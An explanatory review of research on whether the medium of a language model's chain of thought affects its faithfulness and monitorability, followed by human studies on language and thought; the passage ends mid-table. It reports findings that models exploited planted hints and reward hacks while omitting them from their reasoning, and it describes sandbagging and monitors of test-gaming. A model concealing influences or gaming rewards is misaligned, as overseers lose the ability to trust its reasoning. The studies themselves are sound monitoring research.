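# Does the Medium of a Model's Reasoning Change Its Faithfulness and Monitorability?

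## What faithfulness and monitorability mean and how they are measured

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. Older models produced one when a user asked them to work step by step. Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, produce one because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers. People and other models read the traces to check for errors and misconduct. The reasoning medium is the system of signs in which the steps are written, which may be English or something else. Experiments can test whether the choice of medium changes how accurate a model is, or how much a reader can learn from its trace, but the terms need careful definition first.

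A small problem shows what a medium is. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took it from a set of algebra questions. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of the whole population has at least four? The answer is 7.2%, and any of these traces could lead to it:

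| Medium | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|
| English | Of the 30% who own a television, 24% own at least four. So I need 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. |
| Python | `owners = 0.30`; `four = owners * 0.24`; `print(four)` |
| Equation | x = 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072 |
| Shorthand | TV 30 → 4+ 24 of that → 7.2 |

Only the Python trace does not state the result in any form, so something has to run the program to get it. The executor is whatever turns a written trace into an answer. It is a Python interpreter for the Python trace and the model itself for the others.

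### Text that computes and text that explains

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. One pass can fit only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones. When a calculation needs more of these steps than one pass allows, the intermediate results have to go through the written tokens, as the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, so the text is part of the computation.

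On an easy question, the model may not need its chain of thought. It can reach the answer in one forward pass, and the text before the answer then explains what the model had already settled on. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, credit Emmons and colleagues (2025) with making the distinction between necessary and unnecessary chains of thought central to the debate. Emmons and colleagues argued that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks where the model did not need its chain of thought, and that a necessary chain of thought becomes monitorable.

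Reinforcement learning should favor chains of thought that the model uses to compute its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. Chains of thought that are useful to the model may not be readable by anyone else.

### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet observe that process in full, so experimenters often measure reliance instead, which is how much the answer changes when they cut or alter the chain of thought. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a human or another model, can detect some property of interest, such as cheating on a task, from what it sees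 of the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI treats monitorability as dependent on both the monitor and the model, so it rises when the monitor is more capable or when the model's reasoning is easier to follow.

The television problem shows how reliance and legibility can differ. If a model writes "hh3 / q24 ~ v", reliably answers 7.2%, and fails whenever an experimenter deletes the string, reliance is high but legibility is close to zero. If it writes the English version from the table but would have answered 7.2% anyway, the text is legible but had no effect on the answer. The first case has some basis in current models' behaviour. A speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, said that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

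As the forum post points out, a trace can also be faithful without the answer relying on it, or the reverse. In the first case, one earlier computation may produce both an accurate trace and the answer, so deleting the trace would not change the answer. In the second, the answer may depend entirely on the trace, but through a signal hidden in the wording rather than through the visible argument.

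Good monitoring does not require full faithfulness either. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace omits a step, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI's researchers therefore care about faithfulness only insofar as it affects monitoring, and they consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

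### Altering the trace

One of the two main types of test measures how much a model's answer relies on its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this type on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences each, and altered them in several ways.

In a truncation test, the experimenter gives the model none of its chain of thought, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the whole text, the remaining sentences did not help determine it.

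To insert a mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continues from there. In the television problem, the error changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which was not among the choices. It answered 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the text.

The filler test replaces the whole chain of thought with dots. Accuracy was no higher than without reasoning, which suggests that extra computing time alone does not explain why chains of thought help. A paraphrase test rewords the chain of thought. Performance stayed about the same, which is evidence against the phrasing containing a hidden code.

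Reliance on the reasoning trace varied greatly between tasks. The last column of the table gives the area above a curve that plots how often the truncated trace gives the same answer as the full one against how much of the trace remains. An area of zero means that truncation never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Reliance (truncation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
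| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On LogiQA, the chain of thought barely improved accuracy but often changed the answer. So a medium can raise accuracy without raising the model's reliance on its reasoning, or raise reliance without raising accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks. The forum post offers a good explanation, which is that more questions are easy for a larger model, so it can more often override words that an experimenter inserted. Lanham and colleagues considered the same explanation. Similarly, if someone took control of your voice, made you say that everybody in France speaks Italian, and let go just before the last word of "the language most commonly spoken in Paris is", you might still say "French". You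 would be right, but the test would count your answer as unfaithful. Low reliance on a corrupted trace may therefore be weak evidence of how much a model relies on an unaltered one.

A second problem directly affects comparisons between media. Garcia (2026) noticed in *The Last Word Often Wins* that benchmark traces tend to end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When that line was present, corrupting the final third of the steps lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When only that line was removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Garcia then gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly repeated the wrong answer, a 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Much of the effect measured in small models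 therefore came from the position of the answer. English traces usually state their result at the end and Python programs usually do not, so an experimenter who compares the two without controlling for this may mistake a difference in layout for a difference in faithfulness.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) scores how much the probability of the original answer falls when the chain of thought is corrupted. This score still measures reliance on the chain of thought, but it also detects when corruption makes the original answer less likely, even if the model still gives it.

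### Planting a hint

The other kind of test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. The experimenter gives a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours A. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, the score is the share in which the hint appears in the chain of thought as a reason. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023, when they added biasing features to prompts and found that the features changed models' answers but rarely appeared in the explanations.

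Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying class of hints, presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

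Chen and colleagues also tried to increase faithfulness through training. Rewarding correct answers on hard mathematics and coding problems raised it at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. It learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most test settings. A serious limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the models could often answer these quiz questions without a chain of thought, and one would expect omissions in such cases.

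Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that an omission is often a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, since any short text leaves out most of what went on in a large network. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests, such as the filler test. When they sampled 16 traces per case from one small model, at least one trace mentioned the professor hint in about 90% of cases. For hints hidden in metadata, sampling more traces hardly helped. Incompleteness therefore explains only some of the omissions. Even those omissions are a problem for a monitor, which usually gets one trace and needs the missing fact to be in it.

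Published faithfulness percentages are less reliable than they appear because they depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Matching against a list of text patterns classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. Combining the same list with a panel of language models raised the figure to 82.6%, while a single, stricter model acting as judge gave 69.7%. For hints that tested sycophancy (undue agreement with other people's views), the panel method and the judge differed by 43 percentage points, mostly because the panel method accepted any mention of the hint and the judge required evidence that the answer depended on it. One Qwen model ranked first of twelve by one method and seventh by another.

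Young's result is a concern for any comparison between media. A pattern list of English phrases would miss an acknowledgement written in Chinese or in the name of a Python variable. Unless the judge detects acknowledgements equally well in every medium, part of any difference it finds comes from the judge itself.

### Checking the tests against known reasoning

Both families score traces without independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces test cases that supply some of that knowledge. Some problems have essentially one route to the answer. For example, the Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. To count the steps from 22 down to 1, a model has to pass through 11, 34, 17 and so on. Other problems include a hint towards an answer that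 models gave only 0.9% of the time without it, so a model that gives that answer almost certainly used the hint. An experimenter can then compare a metric's score with what the model must have done.

The older experiments are still useful despite their verdict. A truncation test still shows that an answer depended on the text, and a hint test still shows that a trace left out something influential. But a higher score for one medium than for another is evidence only about reliance on the text, or about mentioning hints, until someone ties it to faithfulness by other means. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) look for a measure that does not depend on a particular task. They ask whether the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought or by a shortcut around it, and estimate this from how sensitive the answer is to the tokens in the prompt and in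 the chain of thought. That would allow comparisons across very different tasks, but it still measures the path of influence, and a trace can carry influence in a form nobody can read.

### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, tests the monitor directly with a suite of 13 evaluations of three kinds. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect from the trace why the behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program games its own tests.

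The score multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating cases and leaves 80% of the honest ones unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rates are multiplied so that a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The researchers call the score g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

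Intervention tests need an extra step because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. Then at least (50 − 20) / 50 = 60% of the B answers in the hinted runs must be due to the hint. A monitor that finds the hint's influence in at least 60% of the hinted runs that ended in B gets full marks for true positives, and one that finds it in 30% gets half.

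Monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, but two is a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out harm at larger scale. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computation and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". Some results were weak, including very low scores on one test of reasoning about sycophancy.

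Small samples can produce false alarms in this kind of measurement. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to collapse late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so they were scoring the monitor on chance fluctuations. They now use some samples to decide whether a question counts and the rest to score it.

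Bürger and colleagues used a related measure to test the claim that a chain of thought is monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. They chose hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease, and kept only questions where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct answer without reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a note that the patient might be taking thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a factor. A chain of thought can therefore be necessary for an answer without revealing everything that influenced it.

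These influences were harmless, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a behaviour needs many consecutive steps of its own, as planning a deception might. But a model's need for its trace helps monitoring less than Emmons and colleagues hoped. Even if a medium forced a model to rely on its trace, some of the model's reasoning could stay hidden.

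### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Researchers have often used faithfulness tests as a proxy for monitorability. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that neither can substitute for the other, and give an example of each without the other.

In the first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Li and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random directions were suppressed. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step corresponds to internal activity that affects the verdict. A panel of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses using the code, the trace, the final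 answer and a reference answer. Its grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the panel approved a fluent but technically wrong argument that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. Two human graders with the same material agreed with each other moderately well.

In the second case, a hint test, a monitor correctly sorted all 22 traces by whether an appeal to authority had swayed the answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result does not show what the trace contributed. Seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed.

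The samples are small and the internal evidence in the security case is suggestive at best, so the two cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it, but the argument does not depend on them. A monitor can fail on a faithful trace because the subject is too hard for it, and can succeed on an unfaithful one because the output reveals what the monitor is looking for. Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about oversight to state which property it concerns, what material the monitor saw, and which steps in the argument are untested. They expect better models to make better monitors, which would improve monitorability without showing that any trace was faithful.

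### What else changes with the medium

When a model switches from English to Python, three things usually change together. One is the representation. In the television problem, the English mentions both the televisions and the numbers, while the equation keeps only the numbers. A monitor looking for a mistaken assumption may need the information the equation omits. Another is the executor. If an interpreter runs the program, the arithmetic will be right even if the model is bad at multiplication, and the answer will necessarily depend on the program. A truncation test would therefore show near-total reliance on the program, even if its only line were `print(0.072)`, which doesn't show an overseer where the number came from.

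The last is the model's familiarity with the form. Training data contain a lot of English and Python but very little of any newly invented shorthand, so a poor result in the shorthand may reflect lack of practice. An experimenter can separate representation from executor by giving the same program to an interpreter and to the model to work through, but familiarity is harder to hold constant. When a model switches from English to Swahili, it is still the executor and can make the same argument sentence for sentence, but it has had far less practice writing Swahili, and the monitor has probably had less practice reading it.

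## Experiments on language and thought in people

Psychologists and linguists were asking whether the medium of thought affects thinking long before language models existed. Linguistic relativity is the hypothesis that the language a person speaks influences how that person perceives, remembers or reasons. It is also called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf wrote in 1940 that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages".

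The strong claim that language determines thought implies that people cannot think a distinction their language lacks. A weaker claim is that language only influences thought, so they make the distinction more slowly or less often. A single clear counterexample would refute the strong claim, but the weak one is much harder to refute, and most experiments test some form of it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, also distinguish claims by whether the effect comes from having any language at all or from the features of a particular one, and whether it matters only while a child is growing up or throughout life. The experiments on colour, time, number and space mostly concern particular languages and adults who already speak them.

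### Colour

Russian has no single word that covers all of blue. Speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones.

Many of the older colour experiments relied on memory. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes one kind, in which participants see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the pair straddles a Berinmo boundary. The psychologist Steven Pinker found this unimpressive, because people might remember the colour's name as well as its image, and two fallible memories are more reliable than one.

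In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) designed a task that needed almost no memory. Three blue squares stayed on the screen, one above and two below, and participants pressed a key to show which lower square matched the upper one. The colours came from a series of 20 blues. The two lower squares were sometimes on opposite sides of the participant's own boundary between light and dark blue, and sometimes on the same side. They recruited 26 Russian and 24 English speakers around Boston and analysed data from 21 of each. When asked to sort the squares into light and dark, the two groups put the boundary in almost exactly the same place.

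Each participant did 136 trials with no other task, 136 while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and 136 while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. Rehearsing the digits occupies inner speech, and remembering the grid occupies visual memory. In a pretest, people found the two memory tasks about equally hard. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for trials in which the colours were close together.

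| Second task | Russian speakers, across boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary. Most of that advantage remained during the grid task. It disappeared when they rehearsed digits, with a slight reversal that was not statistically significant. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither group showed one when the colours were further apart. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed people's vision, rehearsing digits should not have removed the advantage. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers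 spontaneously draw on the colour words while looking.

With no second task, the Russian speakers were faster across the boundary but also less accurate (87% against 93%), so they could have gained some of that speed by rushing. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and think they did not.

*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) raised a bigger problem. It used the same task with more trials per colour pair and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, although Russian speakers did have one between *goluboy* and green. The boundary between the blues also shifted depending on whether participants saw more light or dark squares, so it may not be very fixed. Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 result came from the dark blues. Dark pairs are harder to tell apart against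 a light background, and the Russian speakers, who were slower overall, may have lost more time on them, which would make the same-side trials look slow for reasons unrelated to words.

This explanation does not easily account for the effect of rehearsing digits. The colours did not change between conditions, so a gap caused by dark squares should have persisted during rehearsal. The new comparison of Russian and English speakers covered only the condition without a second task, and it was not an exact replication. The monitor could reproduce only 15 of the 20 blues, all 17 Russian speakers had learned another language in early childhood, and 7 of the 18 people in the control group had a first language other than English. The effect may be real, but it is about a tenth of a second in size and evidently fragile.

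Even a robust effect would not show which way the causation runs. BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* quotes a critic, Brown, who asks which came first, the separate Russian word for light blue or the tendency to see it as a separate colour. Many tropical peoples use one word for blue and green, possibly because strong sunlight yellows the lens of the eye. The digit result is some evidence that words matter while people are looking at colours, but it cannot show how Russian came to have two words for blue.

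### Time

English speakers mostly talk about time as if it ran from front to back. Mandarin speakers do this too, but they also use up and down. As *Mental Representations of Time in English Monolinguals, Mandarin Monolinguals, and Mandarin–English Bilinguals* explains, *shàng xīng qī* ("up week") means last week, and *xià gè yuè* ("down month") means next month.

Lera Boroditsky reported in 2001 that this difference affects how people think about time even when they are using English. Mandarin speakers were quicker to confirm that March comes before April if they had just looked at objects arranged vertically, while English speakers were quicker after a horizontal arrangement.

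Chen (2007) repeatedly failed to reproduce the finding, and also found that Mandarin speakers use horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones. January and Kako (2007) reported six more failed attempts.

Boroditsky and colleagues then tried another method in *When time stands upright*. Participants saw two pictures, one after the other, such as photographs of Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed a key to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later time. With the keys side by side, both groups were faster when "earlier" was on the left. With one key above the other, only the Mandarin speakers showed an effect, and they were faster when "earlier" was on top.

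So Mandarin speakers probably do associate earlier with up, but it is less clear that their metaphors are the reason. Chinese text traditionally ran from top to bottom, and years of reading it could produce the same association. The best evidence that the metaphors matter comes from differences within Mandarin. *Which Is in Front of Chinese People, Past or Future?* found that speakers' gestures tended to follow whichever metaphor they were using, even after allowing for age, education and skill in English. It also notes that this may not generalise, because English speakers often gesture sideways when they talk about time, although English metaphors run from front to back.

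### Number

The number experiments found differences in what people could do, not only in how fast they did it. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact quantities. Gordon (2004) described their number words as "one", "two" and "many", but Frank and colleagues (2008) concluded that their language has no word even for "one".

Gordon asked Pirahã speakers to reproduce quantities of objects and found that they did poorly above three. Their errors grew with the quantity, as errors do when people estimate instead of counting. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports the linguist Daniel Everett's stronger claim that Pirahã speakers appear unable to add 1 and 1.

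Frank and colleagues repeated Gordon's matching tasks. Participants matched large quantities almost perfectly when the experimenter laid out a row of objects and they could place one of their own beside each. They also succeeded when the objects were unevenly spaced. They made mistakes when they had to build their row at right angles to the experimenter's, when the experimenter hid the objects first, and when the experimenter put the objects into a can one at a time.

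The tasks they passed show that they can recognise and produce an exact match. They had trouble keeping track of a quantity across a gap in space or time, which English speakers do by counting and remembering the last number word. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reaches much the same conclusion, that number words help with such tasks but people can use numerical concepts without them.

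Results from other groups are mixed. That paper also describes Aboriginal children in northern Australia whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on exact-number tasks, using spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used. But among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, how high people could count limited how well they matched quantities, even in tasks that used no words.

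People without number words usually differ from English speakers in many other ways, such as schooling and the use of money. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) cites a study that partly separates the effect of lacking number words from these other differences. The participants had no number words but lived in a numerate culture, and they still struggled to represent exact quantities.

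Descriptions of a language can also be wrong. Earlier accounts held that Awetý, another Amazonian language, had only five or ten number terms. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) found a shared system of twenty. Anyone relying on the earlier accounts could have mistaken ordinary counting for thought without number words.

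### Space

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, rarely use left and right to describe where things are. According to *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, people in Tenejapa use the slope of the land instead, so they might describe a cup as uphill of a plate on the same table.

Stephen Levinson and colleagues tested whether this carries over to tasks without words. Participants looked at a row of toy animals on a table, turned around to face a second table, and set up the row again. Someone who thinks in terms of left and right will keep the leftmost animal on the left, while someone who thinks in terms of the slope will keep the uphill animal uphill, which puts it on the other side of the body. Tzeltal speakers tended to preserve the uphill-downhill order, and Dutch speakers tended to preserve the left-right order.

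Li and Gleitman (2002) produced both patterns among English speakers alone by changing which landmarks participants could see. Differences in surroundings might therefore explain the gap between Tenejapa and the Netherlands. Levinson and colleagues replied that placing an animal next to a nearby landmark is a different strategy from keeping track of a fixed direction. The distinction is fair, but the cross-language experiments still compare communities that differ in terrain and daily life as well as in language. They do show that people whose language uses a particular spatial system also tend to use that system when they are not speaking.

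### Deciding in a foreign language

Comparing native and foreign languages avoids some of these problems, because experimenters can give the same task to bilingual people from one population and vary only the language. The best-known results concern moral dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

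Costa, Foucart and colleagues found in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that people made substantially more utilitarian choices, sacrificing one person to save five, when they used a foreign language. The researchers proposed that a foreign language provokes less emotion and so weakens the intuitive objection to killing.

In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested that explanation. Using a foreign language dampened people's emotions in both dilemmas but changed their judgments only in the footbridge case, and the drop in emotion did not account for the change. In further scenarios, the language affected judgments when the action broke a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues suggest that norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language, perhaps because people learned them in their native one.

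The effect of using a foreign language on moral judgment shrinks when researchers pool the studies. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis that found the effect only in dilemmas with direct physical contact, such as the footbridge dilemma, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. The influence may be weak and unreliable, or a foreign language may affect several parts of moral judgment at once, and some of these effects may cancel out.

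Using a foreign language also seems to change some choices about risk. People often choose differently when the same options are described as lives saved or as lives lost, which psychologists call a framing effect. *Thinking in a Non-native Language* describes an experiment in which bilinguals were less susceptible to framing in their non-native language. Later studies found that people using a foreign language were also less superstitious and less likely to think that one event caused another just because it came first.

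These results depend little on the vocabulary or grammar of any particular language. The foreign language differs from the native one mainly in how well people know it and what they associate with it.

### Whether thought needs language

All of these experiments involve people who have a language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far needs language at all.

Much of their case rests on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can neither produce nor understand sentences, yet they can do algebra, follow a causal argument, work out what someone else believes and find their way around. Brain imaging of healthy people also supports their case. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen, read, speak or write. It responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer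 code, which engage other areas.

One exception to the pattern comes from a study in which pictures of events activated the language network, though less than sentences did. But people with aphasia understood the pictures as well as people without it, so the network wasn't necessary for understanding them.

Language is not enough for thought either. Some people with genetic conditions or brain injuries have near-typical language and impaired reasoning.

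Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features expected of a good communication system. Common words tend to be short, and word order tends to keep related words close together. The linguist Noam Chomsky has taken ambiguity as evidence that language is not primarily for communication, but they reply that ambiguity is useful because speakers can reuse short words and rely on context for the meaning. A private thought, they add, does not seem ambiguous to the person who has it. They concede that some features of language could have other explanations. This argument is weaker than the aphasia evidence, since a system that evolved for talking to others could still help people think.

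The aphasia cases refute the strong claim for adults, because if one person without usable language can do algebra, algebra doesn't require language in an adult brain. These cases don't refute the weak claim, and Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can help with some tasks. For example, the word "nine" compresses an array of nine objects. They add that the numeral 9 would do the same without engaging the language network.

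In a direct reply, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that two processes can occupy separate brain areas and still depend on each other. Language processing becomes specialised as people grow fluent, but other kinds of thinking may still use categories learned through words. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning tests and had difficulty with tasks such as noticing that cherries and bricks share a colour. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. New categories are easier to learn when they have names. Lupyan and colleagues also compare inner speech with the text that language models write before answering. Writing this text improves the models' performance on many tasks, but not all.

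Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret evidence from people with brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the language network lies close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both. If patients reason worse on average, the loss of language may therefore not be the cause. They attribute the difficulties of language-deprived children partly to missing information, since people learn so much about the world from what others tell them.

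Lupyan (2009) avoided the stroke problem by testing people without brain damage. Under verbal interference, they had trouble grouping things by a shared perceptual feature but could still group things that belong together in a situation. This pattern is very similar to the one in aphasia, and a visual interference task did not produce it. Fedorenko and colleagues are not persuaded, because later brain imaging did not find the language network active when people categorised objects. The experiment is decent evidence that some verbal process helps with this kind of grouping, but the imaging casts doubt on whether that process belongs to the language network.

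In a more philosophical reply, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) argues that people use language mainly to form thoughts and communicate with themselves. Watumull also complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define language, thought or communication. This is overstated, since they give working definitions of language and thought. Watumull has a stronger case in doubting how much the location of brain activity can show about what language is for. But Watumull uses "language" to mean an abstract system in the mind that combines symbols. People with aphasia may still have that system, so under this definition the evidence from aphasia no longer bears on the dispute.

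### Blocking inner speech

The Russian blues experiment and Lupyan's 2009 study both used verbal interference, in which people rehearse irrelevant words or digits to occupy their inner speech. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* explains that rehearsal should disrupt an effect of language that comes from words people are using at that moment, even if they never decided to use them. A few minutes of rehearsal should not disrupt an effect that comes from years of perceptual training.

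Effects of language on perception often fall into the second group. According to *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, speakers of different languages often stop differing in how they perceive colour or motion when they are under verbal interference. Most researchers take this to mean that language contributed during the task but had not reshaped the underlying perception.

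*Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* warns that a weakness of this method is that rehearsal may disrupt more than language. Talking on a phone can impair drivers as badly as being drunk, though nobody thinks driving depends on inner speech. A control task such as the grid helps if it is as demanding as the rehearsal.

*Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language* (Sun, Gao and Zhang, 2019), a conference abstract, describes a task in which people tracked coloured objects. Memorising colour words reduced the advantage for colours with different names, but memorising eight digits did not affect it. An effect that persists while people memorise digits may therefore still depend on language.

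The colour and number effects both depend on words that people use during the task, but colour words only speed up a comparison that people could make anyway, whereas number words hold information that would otherwise be lost. A Russian speaker who is rehearsing digits can still tell the two blues apart, but without the extra speed. A Pirahã speaker who has to reproduce a hidden set of eight objects has no word for "eight" to remember, and has to rely on a less accurate estimate. Frank and colleagues later found that English speakers made similar errors when verbal interference kept them from using number words. A language model's written steps serve a similar purpose to number words when they carry intermediate results.

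### Influence on thought and honesty about it

None of these experiments tested whether people describe their own thinking truthfully. Winawer and colleagues measured how fast people pressed a key. If they had asked a Russian participant whether colour words had helped, the participant could have said no in good faith, and the 124-millisecond effect would have remained. Costa and colleagues recorded which option people chose. A person who would push the man in one language but not in another could give a false account of their reasons in both.

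Verbal interference comes closest to the tests that researchers run on models. Researchers disrupt a person's inner speech and check whether behaviour changes, much as a truncation test removes part of a model's chain of thought. Both methods measure how much behaviour depends on the words, but they can't show whether the words accurately describe the process behind it. Inner speech also leaves no transcript for a monitor to read.

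If Fedorenko and colleagues are right in the dispute over aphasia, people who explain their reasoning in English are often translating thoughts that were not in English, and they can mistranslate them without meaning to deceive.

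## Written notation and thinking aloud in people

People produce something close to a transcript of their thinking when they work a problem out on paper or say their thoughts aloud. Psychologists have used both to study whether notation changes how well people reason and whether people's spoken reports reflect what they are thinking. Comparisons of spoken languages leave these questions open.

### Numerals

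Most people find 73 × 27 easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) explain the difference by separating information a reader can see on the page (external) from information the reader has to remember or work out (internal), which takes more mental effort. They extended the analysis in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995).

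To multiply 73 by 27, you multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and add up the four results. Zhang and Norman break each of these multiplications into five steps. The table shows the steps for the 7 and the 2, which stand for 70 and 20.

| Step | Arabic (7 in 73, 2 in 27) | Roman (LXX, XX) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the powers of ten | See that both digits are in the tens place | Remember that L and X stand for tens |
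| Add the powers | Count the places: tens times tens gives hundreds | Remember that tens times tens gives hundreds |
| Find the basic values | Remember that the shapes mean seven and two | Remember that L is five tens, then count the Xs |
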